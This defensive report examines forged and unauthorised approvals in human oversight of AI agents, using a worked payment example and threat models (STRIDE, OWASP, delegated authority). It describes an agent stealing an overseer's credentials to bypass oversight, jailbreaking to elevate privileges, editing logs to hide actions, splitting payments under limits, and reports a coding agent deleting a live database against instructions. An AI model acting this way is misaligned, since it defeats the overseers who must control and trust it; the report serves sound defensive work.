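# Forged and Unauthorised Approvals in Human Oversight of AI: Authentication, Access Control and Decision Records

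## What is an AI oversight coordinator, and what does it have to trust?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can call other software to take actions, such as sending an email, changing a database or moving money. Organisations often let agents do routine work alone but require a person's approval before certain actions. When there are many requests and several people who might answer them, software has to queue the requests, show each one to a suitable person, store the answer, and then release or block the action. Names for this software vary, and this report calls it an oversight coordinator. A request waiting in the queue is a decision item. The stored answer is a decision record, which states that a given person approved or refused a given item at a given time. The record is useful only if that person really made the decision, had the authority to make it, and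 was deciding about the action that then took place.

An agent may pause for a person's input because an action is high-stakes or irreversible, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) puts it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives examples such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process or making a high-value payment. The agent can start these operations, but the organisation keeps the power to authorise them. An agent may also pause because it is unclear what its user wants, and asking takes less time than a day of work in the wrong direction. There is also a legal reason to pause. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses, requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system, and a consent screen before the work begins does not let them do this.

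Requiring human approval for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people review requests badly when they face a stream of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that proposes payments to suppliers. Ana may approve payments up to €10,000 and Ben up to €100,000. Chloe audits and Dev administers the queue, and neither approves payments. Item 417 is a payment of €48,000.

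### The life of item 417

The agent reads an invoice and calls the payment tool. A rule holds the call because payments need a person's approval. Ordinary access-control software can only allow or deny, but Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that agents need more outcomes, including escalation to a human. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the whole call as a snapshot, with the tool's name, the parameters and a risk assessment, and later resumes from it so that the parameters cannot change in between. While it waits, the item is *proposed*. The coordinator has only what the agent handed over, and nothing in the snapshot proves that the invoice is genuine. The arrangement also assumes that the agent has no other way to pay. If it holds the bank password too, it can bypass the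 queue.

Next the item is *queued*. The same design sends the request to designated approvers under the tool's permission policy and tells the agent that an answer is pending, so it can continue other work. For item 417, the policy has to choose Ben rather than Ana, using only the amount. A wrong amount or an unnoticed change to the policy sends the item to the wrong person, even though all the software works as designed. There must also be a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, an item that times out either ends or stays on hold, and is never treated as approved.

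When Ben opens the item, the coordinator has *shown* it to him. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, calls for displaying the material fields of the transaction, any risk warnings, the relevant evidence or exceptions, and the role in which the person is approving. Current interfaces probably don't come close to this. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, follow the agent's multi-step plan and remember its earlier actions, but most systems present the work as the agent frames it. The coordinator can log that it sent a page to Ben's browser, but it has to trust that the browser displayed the page faithfully and that Ben read it.

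Ben *claims* the item, which reserves it for him and stops two approvers from answering at once. The coordinator has to link this claim to a principal, which is a person or system with an identity it recognises. Ben is a principal, and so is the payment agent. Authentication is the check on who is making a request, for example by a password or a key held on a phone. To avoid repeating that check at every click, the coordinator gives Ben's browser a secret after login, called the session token, and the browser sends it back with each later request. A session is the period during which that token works. When the claim on item 417 arrives, the coordinator can establish that the sender holds Ben's token, but it has to assume that the sender is still Ben.

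Ben has *decided* when he presses a button, and products differ in which buttons they offer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds that some products offer only allow or deny, others offer approve, edit or reject, and a few allow comments to be attached to an approval. If Ben changes the amount, he is no longer approving what the agent proposed, and any check on his limit has to run again on the new figure.

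The coordinator then *records* the decision. This relies on its clock and database, and on everyone who can write to them, which may well include Dev. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) pairs a signed approval record with a reference to its place in a sequence, to guard against someone later denying or altering the approval.

The last step is to carry out the action if it was approved and block it if it was rejected. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. The researchers ran each workflow from the same state with Approve and with Reject, and intercepted the outgoing requests to see what would have happened. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four performed the action after Reject. Three of these never checked the answer and went on to send a customer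 reply, queue a video and publish a social media post, respectively. The fourth had a rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved". The study used public workflows chosen because their approval paths could be interpreted, so four in 59 is not a failure rate for live company systems. But it does show that an action can go ahead even when the rejection is recorded correctly. In Ben's case, the database could hold his refusal while the €48,000 still left the account.

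An approved action may also never run. In tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions never ran because the software did not reschedule the approved step after certain pauses. An approval can also become outdated before the action runs. In a simulated bank, the approver allowed a transfer only if a reserve would remain afterwards. Another payment settled first and used up the margin, but the transfer still went through in every approved run of that test.

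### Why a correct login does not settle authority

Now suppose Ana opens item 417 and approves it in her own session, using her own password and computer. Authentication has succeeded, but the payment is €38,000 over her limit.

Authorisation is the separate check on whether a principal may take a particular action. It needs facts that a login doesn't supply, in this case Ana's limit and the item's amount. Companies usually assign permissions through roles, which are named jobs with a set of permissions, rather than person by person. Roles help only to the extent that they separate people whose permissions should differ. If Ana and Ben both hold the role "approver" and the coordinator checks nothing else, Ana's approval of item 417 goes through regardless of her limit.

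Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, make the same distinction between authentication, which identifies an actor, and authority, which defines what that actor may do. *Provable Authority* states, "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority." A stronger login would make it more certain that Ana pressed the button, but it would not raise her limit.

There is also a gap between the account and the person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the author's own company, a London fintech startup that was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its software. GitHub, which hosts the code, enforced the rule. Excluding automatic updates by bots, 263 changes entered the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026, each with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only such approval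 came from an AI coding agent using Manji's account. Manji had decided some of the agent's approvals himself and left others to the agent, and he kept no record of which were which.

This example comes from one small team, and the person describing it is the one whose account the agents used. The sample size hardly matters to the main point, because GitHub's record names an account and has no place to record who decided. Nobody stole anything, and no login failed. A coordinator that treats "Ben's account approved item 417" as "Ben approved item 417" makes the same assumption that the audit evidence at Manji's company depended on.

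### The Coordinator in CHAP

Most of the designs so far describe a step or two of this process. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) specifies a whole service. The draft, which the company Brightbeam AI released in June 2026, defines a common message format for people and agents who work on shared tasks. They work in a workspace, which has a list of members, a set of rules, tasks and a log. Each message names its sender, its recipient and a method, such as "approve" or "reject". A central service, which the draft also calls the Coordinator, checks each message, passes it on and appends it to the log.

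The Coordinator first checks that the message is well formed and that the workspace is active and supports the method. It then looks up the sender among the known participants and checks that the recipient is valid. Next it checks whether the sender's role, scope and authority cover the method, which is the question Ana's approval raises. It then rejects stale and repeated messages and, if the workspace uses signatures, verifies the sender's signature. Last, it applies the rules for moving a task from one state to another and the workspace's own policy. If everything passes, it changes the task's state and writes the log entry as a single step, so that either both happen or neither does. Shahid and colleagues call this the crucial property. In the payments company, it would mean that item 417 can never become "approved" without an entry to explain it, and that a rejected attempt by Ana leaves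 no entry that looks like an approval.

That is a sensible pipeline, but the authority check is one line of pseudocode, which the draft offers as an illustration, not a requirement. The protocol deliberately does not standardise risk thresholds or a policy language, so Ana's €10,000 limit exists in CHAP only if her company adds it.

An example from the draft shows why it matters when this check runs. A customer-support agent proposes a goodwill credit, which a reviewer has to approve. The reviewer rewrites the message and raises the amount above the limit for a single reviewer. The Coordinator opens a vote among a credit board, and another agent issues the credit only after two members vote yes. If the service had compared the amount with the reviewer's limit only when the item entered the queue, it would have missed the problem, because the reviewer's edit created it.

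Deployers also largely decide how to establish identity, because the core of CHAP does not prescribe a login system. Optional add-ons connect it to a company's existing login or to credentials from outside bodies such as a professional regulator, and another add-on supplies the signatures. Under the draft's threat model, each name should be tied to a verified identity before its holder joins a workspace. But a minimal deployment can run without any add-ons, and in the current pipeline a "known" sender then only needs to be a name on the member list. Something in front of the Coordinator therefore has to make sure that a message from "Ben" comes from Ben.

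Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the Coordinator in a minimal deployment is a trusted service, though signatures and a linked log can expose some of its faults. They also say that the protocol does not defend against a person who approves without reading. They have two working implementations that pass the same tests, but have yet to run pilots and comparative studies. CHAP is therefore good evidence of what a careful designer thinks such a service must check, but it provides very little evidence yet of how well those checks work in practice.

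### The view from outside

CHAP follows messages through one service, while *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) starts with what surrounds such a service. The paper, by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, uses a data-flow diagram as its model. Security engineers draw these diagrams to show who sends what to whom before they look for threats. Dashed lines mark where data crosses from one level of rights to another.

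The oversight personnel are at the centre of the diagram. The AI system sends them data about its operation, and they send interventions back, such as a command to shut down. A separate oversight IT system receives the operating data and returns decision support. Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. Management, labelled "superior", gives the overseers instructions and receives reports. An external advisory board supplies guidelines.

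Each party has a privilege level, and there are five: advisory board, user, AI, human oversight and superior. The board has no rights inside the system at all. The overseers have to rank above the AI, since otherwise they could not intervene on it, and that makes their login credentials valuable to an attacker. Ditz and colleagues list those credentials among the assets to protect, and go on to use the diagram to search for threats such as their theft. They find three ways in:

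| Entry point | Privilege levels it admits | In the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| User login | User, AI, human oversight, superior | Staff who give invoices to the agent |
| Oversight personnel login | Human oversight, superior | Ana and Ben |
| Access of superiors | Superior | Management |

Management can use all three. A finance director could therefore use the system in which Ben approves payments, but the coordinator cannot tell from that access whether the director may approve payments herself.

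The diagram is deliberately coarse. It has no data store, so it shows no queue or decision records, and interventions go from the overseer to the AI system without passing through a coordinator. Ditz and colleagues expect anyone with a real system to fill in the boxes with more detailed diagrams. For the payments company, the oversight IT system box would have to include the queue, the records and the step that releases a payment. The single level for human oversight would also have to be split, because it gives Ana and Ben identical rights and has no obvious place for Dev, who administers the queue they both depend on but approves nothing.

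## How can a recorded decision be invalid?

A decision record must be correct about the person, the authority and the action, and it must remain unaltered after the coordinator writes it. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so a record can be invalid in four ways.

### Four versions of item 417

An unauthorised decision is one made by a correctly identified person who had no authority to make it. When Ana approves item 417 beyond her limit, for example, authentication works but authorisation fails. The record still shows accurately who approved what, so anyone with a list of limits can find the problem fairly easily later by comparing them with the approvals.

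If someone else approves the item as Ben, using his password or session token, authentication has failed and the record lacks authenticity because it names the wrong person. This is a forged decision, meaning one recorded in the name of a principal who did not make it. The authorisation check still passes because Ben may approve €48,000, so a stricter check on limits would not help. The entry also looks the same as a genuine one. A decision can be forged in this sense even with the account holder's permission. Manji let his coding agent approve software changes through his account, and some of those approvals were forged.

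In another version, Ben approves a payment to a supplier, but the money goes to a different bank account. This could happen if the approval identifies the supplier only by name, the payment software looks up the account number when it pays, and someone edits the supplier file between the approval and the payment. Ben's login is valid and the payment is within his limit, but the software doesn't check that the action about to run matches the one he approved, so the link between the two is lost. Action binding restores that link by making an approval valid only for the exact action the approver was asked about.

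In the last case, Ben refuses item 417, but Dev, who administers the queue, later changes "refused" to "approved" in the database. If the coordinator releases payments based on the stored status, the edit also gets the supplier paid. Every check at the time of the decision worked, but the protection of the stored record failed, and the record lost its integrity. The result is again a forged decision, because Ben never gave the approval recorded in his name.

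Dev's edit also casts doubt on the records he left alone. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu describe non-repudiation as a property of a record that prevents the responsible party from credibly denying an action or the authority behind it. If Dev can edit entries without leaving a trace, Ben can disown approvals he really gave, and nobody can refute him.

### What STRIDE finds in human oversight

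Threat modelling means searching a system for weaknesses from an attacker's point of view. Ditz and colleagues apply it to human oversight using STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The list of assets to protect includes the overseers' credentials, any stored data about users and several abstract assets. The abstract assets include confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are standard in computer security, and four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The conditions are that overseers understand the AI system, can intervene in it, control their own actions and have intentions that fit the job. Because of these conditions, the analysis can treat bribing or threatening an overseer as an attack even if nobody breaks into a computer.

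Spoofing means acting under a false identity, as in the version where someone else approves as Ben. Ditz and colleagues call the overseers the "obvious target" and their login the point of entry. An attacker might trick an overseer into giving up credentials, for example by phishing, or intercept them on a poorly secured remote connection. Everything the intruder then does looks like the overseer's own work. The paper therefore classifies this as an attack on the overseer's self-control as well as on confidentiality.

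The impostor may also be the AI agent itself. Agents often reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to AI systems over a shared protocol. An agent might use a poorly secured server to obtain an overseer's credentials and impersonate the overseer, which would bypass oversight completely. Ditz and colleagues base this concern on research into scheming, where a model pursues objectives that differ from what its users expect.

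They also argue that the credentials are not an attacked asset in this scenario, because the agent doesn't expose confidential data outside the application. That is hard to accept for whoever has to deal with the incident afterwards. Once the payment agent has held Ben's password, copies may remain in its memory or logs, so the company has to replace the password even if it was never exposed outside the application.

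Under tampering, the paper concentrates on inputs to the AI system, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads. An invoice with hidden instructions could change what the payment agent proposes, but this happens before the item reaches the queue. The paper covers log edits under repudiation, which includes prohibited operations that the system cannot trace. An AI system that can write to the log could hide what it did, and so could an overseer acting under bribery or threats. Dev's edit is similar, but it creates an approval that nobody gave rather than hiding an operation.

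Information disclosure means reading data without permission. In the paper, the main targets are the data passing between the AI system and the overseers, and between the overseers and their support software. An outsider who reads the queue could learn whose login is worth stealing, though reading it doesn't by itself forge anything.

Ditz and colleagues describe overseers who intervene in an AI system that is already running, so a denial-of-service attack on their network would prevent them from stopping it. Item 417 is a payment that waits for approval, so the same attack would leave a supplier unpaid. That failure is less dangerous, provided that the coordinator never treats a missing response as approval.

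Elevation of privilege means gaining rights beyond those granted, and the paper discusses it only for the AI system. An attacker might jailbreak the system by getting around the safeguards on its behaviour, then exploit software flaws until the system has rights similar to the overseers'. The system could then overwrite their interventions. Ana's approval would ordinarily count as elevation of privilege too, but the diagram gives all overseers the same level of rights, so she crosses no boundary in it.

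### How far the analysis goes

Ditz and colleagues' analysis is abstract. They did not attack a working oversight system or count incidents, and they leave practitioners to estimate how easy and how damaging each attack would be. The claim that the login is the obvious target is therefore an expert judgement. It's plausible, because stealing Ben's password gives an attacker all of Ben's rights at once, but the paper has no data on how much more often this happens than, for example, an edit to the records.

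The countermeasures are the weaker half of the paper. The six headings are intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, training and red teaming, in which an independent group simulates attacks. Encryption protects Ben's password as it crosses the network, but not if he types it into a convincing fake site. Against fake sites, the paper relies mainly on training, including simulated phishing. It has no heading for phishing-resistant login, which uses a credential that a fake site cannot capture and reuse. It also has no heading for access control by role, so a company could adopt all six measures and still let Ana approve item 417.

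The six measures are little more effective in the other two versions of item 417. None would tie Ben's approval to one bank account. Intrusion detection might flag an edit to the records, but changing the database is part of Dev's normal work, so his edit may not stand out.

Ditz and colleagues call the list a "starting point and minimal set" and say that real systems will need additions, so the gaps don't refute their analysis. But the gaps make the list a poor checklist for a company that runs an approval queue, because a minimal set should include the measures every such company needs.

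### Authority that fails while everything works

Ditz and colleagues mostly ask how an attacker could get into the system or corrupt it. Bucci, Caballero and Karp assume that the infrastructure works and ask how delegated authority can still fail. Delegated authority is a right to act that one party exercises on behalf of another, as Ben does for the company when he approves a payment. Their undated draft, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, comes from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group that works on standards for digital identity. The draft lists five ways delegated authority can fail.

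Authority is not properly *bounded* if the grant is wider than the task requires, and not properly *enforced* if a limit exists but nothing checks it at the moment of action. Either failure could explain Ana's approval. The company has to change her role if the role allows payments of any size, or change the coordinator if the role has a limit that the coordinator doesn't apply. The decision record would look the same in both cases, so investigators would also need to know what the permissions were that day.

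Authority is not properly *authenticated* if the wrong party is using it, as with the forged approval in Ben's name. The draft also includes in this category the less obvious mistake of treating a successful login as proof that the person should still be acting.

Authority is properly *attested* only if an adequate, verifiable record links the authorisation to what was carried out. Bucci and colleagues report a deployment that signed the permissions and the request as two separate documents. An adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A single signature over both fixed the problem. This is the same weakness as in the switched payment, and signatures alone don't prevent it. If Ben signs "I approve item 417" and the payment details are in another file, his signature can be valid even though the money goes elsewhere. The draft doesn't name the system, so the account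 illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The fifth failure is authority not properly *interpreted*, where the system carries out a valid instruction but the result isn't what the person meant. The draft compares this to asking someone to buy milk and getting the wrong kind. For example, Ben might approve "settle the account with this supplier", meaning one invoice, and the agent might pay every open invoice. Whether this counts as a switched payment depends on how precisely the decision item described the action.

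The draft adds the question of timing to the four versions of item 417. Suppose Ben approves the payment at ten, the company removes him as an approver at eleven, and the payment runs at noon. He had authority when he decided but not when the money moved. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check current authority before each action, though they accept that authority can always be withdrawn between the check and the action. The company must decide whether Ben's earlier approval should lapse. It probably should if he left under suspicion of fraud, and it may not need to if he only moved to another department.

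The draft also reports an unauthorised act by a correctly identified contributor. An AI agent and a person wrote a proposal together for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and submitted it through an open GitHub route without the working group's authorisation. One record showed that the contributor was valid and another showed that the submission was unauthorised, but nothing connected the two records. The incident was small, but it has the same structure as Ana's approval.

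The draft's scope is slightly inconsistent. It explicitly excludes system compromise, but its authentication category includes compromised identities and leaked credentials. Dev's edit does not clearly fit in the draft, because the draft assumes that the record-keeping systems work correctly.

### OWASP on inherited credentials

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The third risk is identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

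Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains in his slides *Agentic Security* that agents often reuse credentials that happen to be in their context, memory or a tool's response, even if nobody meant to pass them on. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent when a task passes between them. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

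At the payments company, the equivalent would be an agent that comes across Ben's session token in a saved browser log and could then approve its own payments as Ben. Ditz and colleagues also describe an agent with an overseer's credentials, but their agent seeks them out. In the OWASP example, the agent finds the credential by accident and needs no aims of its own. A company that trusts its agent's behaviour therefore still has to keep approvers' credentials out of the agent's reach. The slides recommend tokens that work only within one workflow, and repeated authorisation checks.

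In the slides, ASI03 is mainly about what agents inherit, so it applies most directly to forged approvals. Another category, human-agent trust exploitation, covers a case missing from all four versions of item 417. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment.

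That approval could pass every check in this section, because the right person gave it, within the right limit and for the exact payment that went out, and nobody changed the record afterwards. A coordinator can establish that a decision is valid in this sense, but not that it was a good one.

### Who can cause which failure

Ditz and colleagues name criminals seeking ransom and foreign governments among the likely attackers. Such an outsider has no account at the company, so his most direct route is to act as Ben. The outsider has no limit of his own to exceed, but he might persuade or bribe Ana to exceed hers. He might also get the bank details in the supplier file changed to redirect the payment. To alter the records, he would first have to break into the database, which would give him the same powers as Dev.

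An insider's job determines what they can do. Ana can exceed her limit. Dev can edit records, and if he can also reset passwords, he can log in as Ben. Whoever maintains the supplier file can redirect an approved payment. Together, the company's staff can cause all four failures, which is a reason not to give one person several of these jobs.

An insider may also be acting under threat. If someone forces Ben to approve item 417, every detail in the record will still be accurate. Bucci and colleagues propose a signal of whether the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect or revoke it, inferred from the person's presence, responsiveness and usual behaviour. This signal might show that Ben is ill or unreachable, but it would probably miss a threat against him if he is at his usual desk at his usual time.

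The AI agent can forge Ben's approval if it can reach his credentials, and alter records if it can write to them. It can change the payment after Ben approves it if it still controls the payment details. It can't give itself Ana's authority, but it can use hers in a way the company never intended. An invoice for €48,000 can become five payments of €9,600, each of which Ana may approve if the coordinator checks each payment against her limit separately. Bucci and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a delegate combines several grants to do more than any single grant was meant to allow. They attribute it to the lack of a check on the total. An agent with no hostile aim could split the invoice simply because Ana answers faster than Ben.

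A compromised coordinator can cause all four failures by itself, because it decides whether to check Ana's limit, writes down who approved, releases the payment and keeps the record. Some of the checks therefore have to run outside the coordinator. For example, the payment system could verify Ben's signature itself, and another service could keep a copy of the log that the coordinator cannot rewrite. Neither threat model examines a compromised coordinator closely. Ditz and colleagues treat the oversight software mainly as something an attacker might flood or spy on, and Bucci and colleagues assume that it works.

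The table gives the main defences for each version of item 417 and some ways around them.

| What happens to item 417 | Main defences | What can still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves it beyond her limit | Check the amount and her current limit when she decides and again before payment; check totals across related payments | Someone who can edit the limits; a coordinator that skips the check |
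| Someone else approves it as Ben | Phishing-resistant login; short sessions; fresh proof of identity before large payments | Malicious software on Ben's computer; Ben letting an agent use his account |
| Ben approves one payment and another goes out | An approval that covers the exact amount and bank account, which the payment system verifies | A false description of the payment on Ben's screen |
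| Someone changes the record afterwards | Signed entries; a copy of the log that neither Dev nor the coordinator can rewrite | An entry that was already false when the coordinator wrote it |

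## Who may see, claim and decide an item in the queue?

Ana's approval of a payment above her limit should be the easiest of the four failures to prevent. The coordinator already has her identity and the payment amount, so it only has to check them against the company's rules before accepting her answer. Most companies base those rules on roles.

### The model behind roles

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out the formal model that later work on roles builds on. Its base version has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A user is a human being, although the paper allows for extending the idea to autonomous agents. A role is a job function with the authority that goes with it. A permission lets its holder do something to one or more objects, such as crediting an account. In a session, one user works with some or all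 of their roles switched on. Four relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R lists which users have which roles. One of its entries is (Ben, senior approver).
- PA ⊆ P × R lists which permissions belong to which roles.
- user(s) is the one user to whom session s belongs, and it stays the same for the whole session.
- roles(s) is the set of roles switched on in session s. It can change, but it can only contain roles that UA gives to that user.

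The permissions available in a session then follow:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

Ben therefore never holds a permission directly. If he moves to another department, the company removes one entry from UA without searching for everything he could do. Sandhu and colleagues also want it to be about as easy to find out what a role allows as who has it. Chloe needs both lists when she audits the queue. But many products only list who has a role, so the later proposal for a standard made the list of what a role allows optional.

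*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, splits each permission into an operation and an object. It defines a function called CheckAccess, which takes a session, an operation and an object, and returns "true" if at least one role active in the session has permission for that operation on that object. A revised version of the proposal became an American national standard in 2004.

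Because permissions in both models can only allow actions, a rule such as "Dev may not approve payments" has to be a constraint, which is a condition that the relations must satisfy. The base model has no constraints, so a company buying "role-based access control" should ask whether the product has them.

### Six rights over one queue

Mainframe systems used roles to separate administrative jobs long before there were AI agents to supervise. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, an operator can use every resource but can't change permissions, a security officer can change permissions but can't use the resources, and an auditor can read the logs. A queue of decision items needs finer divisions, because "access to the queue" covers at least six rights. The table shows how the payments company might divide them. It adds a security officer, who manages roles and limits so that Dev doesn't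 have to.

| Role | View | Claim | Decide | Reassign | Delegate | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior approver (Ana) | Items up to €10,000 | Same items | Same items, except her own requests | Can return her own claims to the queue | No | No |
| Senior approver (Ben) | Items up to €100,000 | Same items | Same items, except his own requests | Can return his own claims to the queue | To a named person, for a fixed period | No |
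| Auditor (Chloe) | All items and records | No | No | No | No | No |
| Queue administrator (Dev) | Item number, status and age | No | No | Among people who may already decide the item | No | Queue settings, but not roles or limits |
| Security officer | No payment details | No | No | No | No | Roles and limits, with a second person's confirmation |
| Payment agent | Status of its own items | No | No | No | No | No |

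Viewing needs its own column because items can contain salaries or bank details, and Dev can find a stuck item without reading either. The same people should be able to claim and decide an item, because someone who could claim item 417 but not decide it could hold up the payment indefinitely. Even Ben's claims should expire if he goes home without answering.

Anyone who can reassign an item can choose who decides it. If Dev knows that one senior approver never opens the attachments, he can send her every doubtful invoice. The coordinator could pick at random among eligible approvers and show Chloe any manual changes to the assignment.

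In this table, "decide" covers both approving and refusing, although a company might let more people refuse than approve. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. One of the recommended actions is to hold the payment, which the paper classes as reversible. Similarly, Ana could be allowed to put item 417 on hold but not to release it. The company would have to accept that a careless or malicious hold can make a payment late.

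The payment agent's row is almost empty, and the company has to enforce those limits through the agent's credentials, not its instructions. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code, but the agent held credentials for the real system. Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared until someone restored them. An instruction not to approve payments would be equally weak if the agent had access to Ben's account.

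### The rule for item 417

The coordinator can decide whether to accept an answer with a rule like this:

```
Accept a decision by user u on item i in session s only if:
  1. s is open and belongs to u;
  2. u still has a role, switched on in s, that permits deciding payments;
  3. u and i belong to the same tenant;
  4. the amount of i is within u's current limit;
  5. u did not request i and has no recorded conflict of interest;
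  6. i is still waiting, and u holds the claim on it.
Otherwise refuse, and leave the item waiting.
```

If Ben has claimed item 417, he meets all six conditions. Ana fails the fourth, because €48,000 is more than €10,000. Chloe and Dev fail the second.

Only the second condition is about roles. The tenant in the third condition is one of several organisations that share an installation of the software. If the payments company ran its coordinator for 20 client firms and used roles for everything, it would need a junior and a senior approver role for each client, which makes 40 roles. A third limit would raise that to 60. Conflicts of interest don't fit into roles, because Ben may request one payment and have nothing to do with the next.

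*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the usual alternative to role-based access control, attribute-based access control, which evaluates facts about the person, the object, the action and the circumstances. The two work well together because Ben's role can establish that he approves payments, while attributes determine whether he may approve a particular one.

Attributes are only as reliable as their sources. The coordinator should take the amount from its own stored copy of the item, never from a figure the browser sends with the answer. It should take Ben's limit from a system that neither Ben nor the agent can edit. A conflict of interest is harder to check, because the coordinator has a record of Ben's link to his brother-in-law's firm only if Ben has declared it.

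A company may also want to include risk as an attribute, so that unusual payments need a more senior approver. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against having a language model classify the risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the request. Text in an invoice could cause the model to classify the payment as routine. AWS recommends using fixed rules as the authority, with a model's classification as an optional input that those rules check again. The same caution applies to every attribute in the rule. If the agent reports the amount as €4,800, Ana passes the check even if the real amount is above her limit.

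### Checking when the answer arrives

A coordinator often applies its rules when it builds the list of items on someone's screen, so item 417 is missing from Ana's list or appears with the approve button greyed out. This is useful, but it doesn't by itself stop her from approving the item. The button only makes her browser send a request to the coordinator's server, and software she controls can send the same request without it. The server therefore has to run the whole rule when the request arrives, immediately before it records the decision.

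A common mistake is to check that a reviewer may perform a type of action, but not that she may perform it on the item she names. For example, the server confirms that Ana is logged in and may decide payments, then accepts whichever item number her request contains. She is allowed to decide item 416, for €900, but not item 417, yet a request that names 417 also goes through. Security engineers call this broken object-level authorisation. OWASP put it first in its 2023 list of risks for application programming interfaces, the channels through which programs send each other requests. Long random item numbers make the flaw harder to exploit but don't fix it, because people forward links and the numbers turn up in logs.

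CheckAccess takes the object as one of its inputs, so the formal model can check access to an individual item. It no longer does so if a developer passes "payments" instead of "item 417". The same check should run on every route to an item, including its attachments, its comments and any button that approves several items together, where each item needs its own check.

A user's role can also change between seeing an item and deciding it. Suppose Ben claims item 417 at ten, and the security officer removes his approver role at eleven while the page is still open in his browser. Ferraiolo and colleagues let the system's builder choose what happens to a session when its user loses a role. The software may end the session at once, switch off the role within it, or leave the role active until the user logs out. In their own formal description, they specify that the session ends.

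Waiting for Ben's session to end is dangerous in an approval queue. CheckAccess checks the roles active in the session but doesn't recheck the user-role assignments (UA), so he could keep approving payments all afternoon after losing the role. The rule's second condition therefore requires that he still have the role. The coordinator should also cancel his claim, or item 417 will stay claimed by someone who can no longer decide it.

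In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, a sensible safeguard can make this problem worse. Every workflow carries a "security context", a record of the organisation, user, role, permitted tools and expiry time. Each component must check this record and must not act without it. Components may pass on a narrower version but never a broader one. The record stays unchanged for the life of the workflow so that nobody can add rights to it, but this means it can still show Ben as an approver after he has stopped being one.

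A short expiry time limits the damage for quick tasks. An item that waits overnight needs either a fresh context when somebody opens it or a separate check of that person's current role. Fatouros and colleagues describe an architecture and a plan for evaluating it, but don't claim to have validated it in production, so there is no evidence yet on how often this would matter.

### The coordinator as a confused deputy

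The payments company's coordinator can release any payment, because it must carry out whatever its approvers decide. That makes it a useful target for someone who can't release payments. A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

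The same thing happens if Ana's request reaches the coordinator and the coordinator asks the bank to pay €48,000. The bank checks the coordinator's credentials, finds them valid and pays, but nobody has checked Ana. The coordinator has to apply the rule to the person who sent the answer before it uses its own powers. Narrowing those powers also helps, for example by giving the part of the software that pays small invoices a credential with a €10,000 ceiling. The payment system could also require proof that Ben approved that exact payment, which action binding covers.

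Callback tokens can also give rise to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. AWS Step Functions, a service that runs multi-step workflows, can pause a workflow and issue a task token, a long string that identifies the waiting step. In the arrangement AWS recommends for separate reviewers, an approval application receives the token, shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token with the answer. The reviewers don't normally call Step Functions themselves. The application holds the credentials and acts for them, so it could be tricked in this way.

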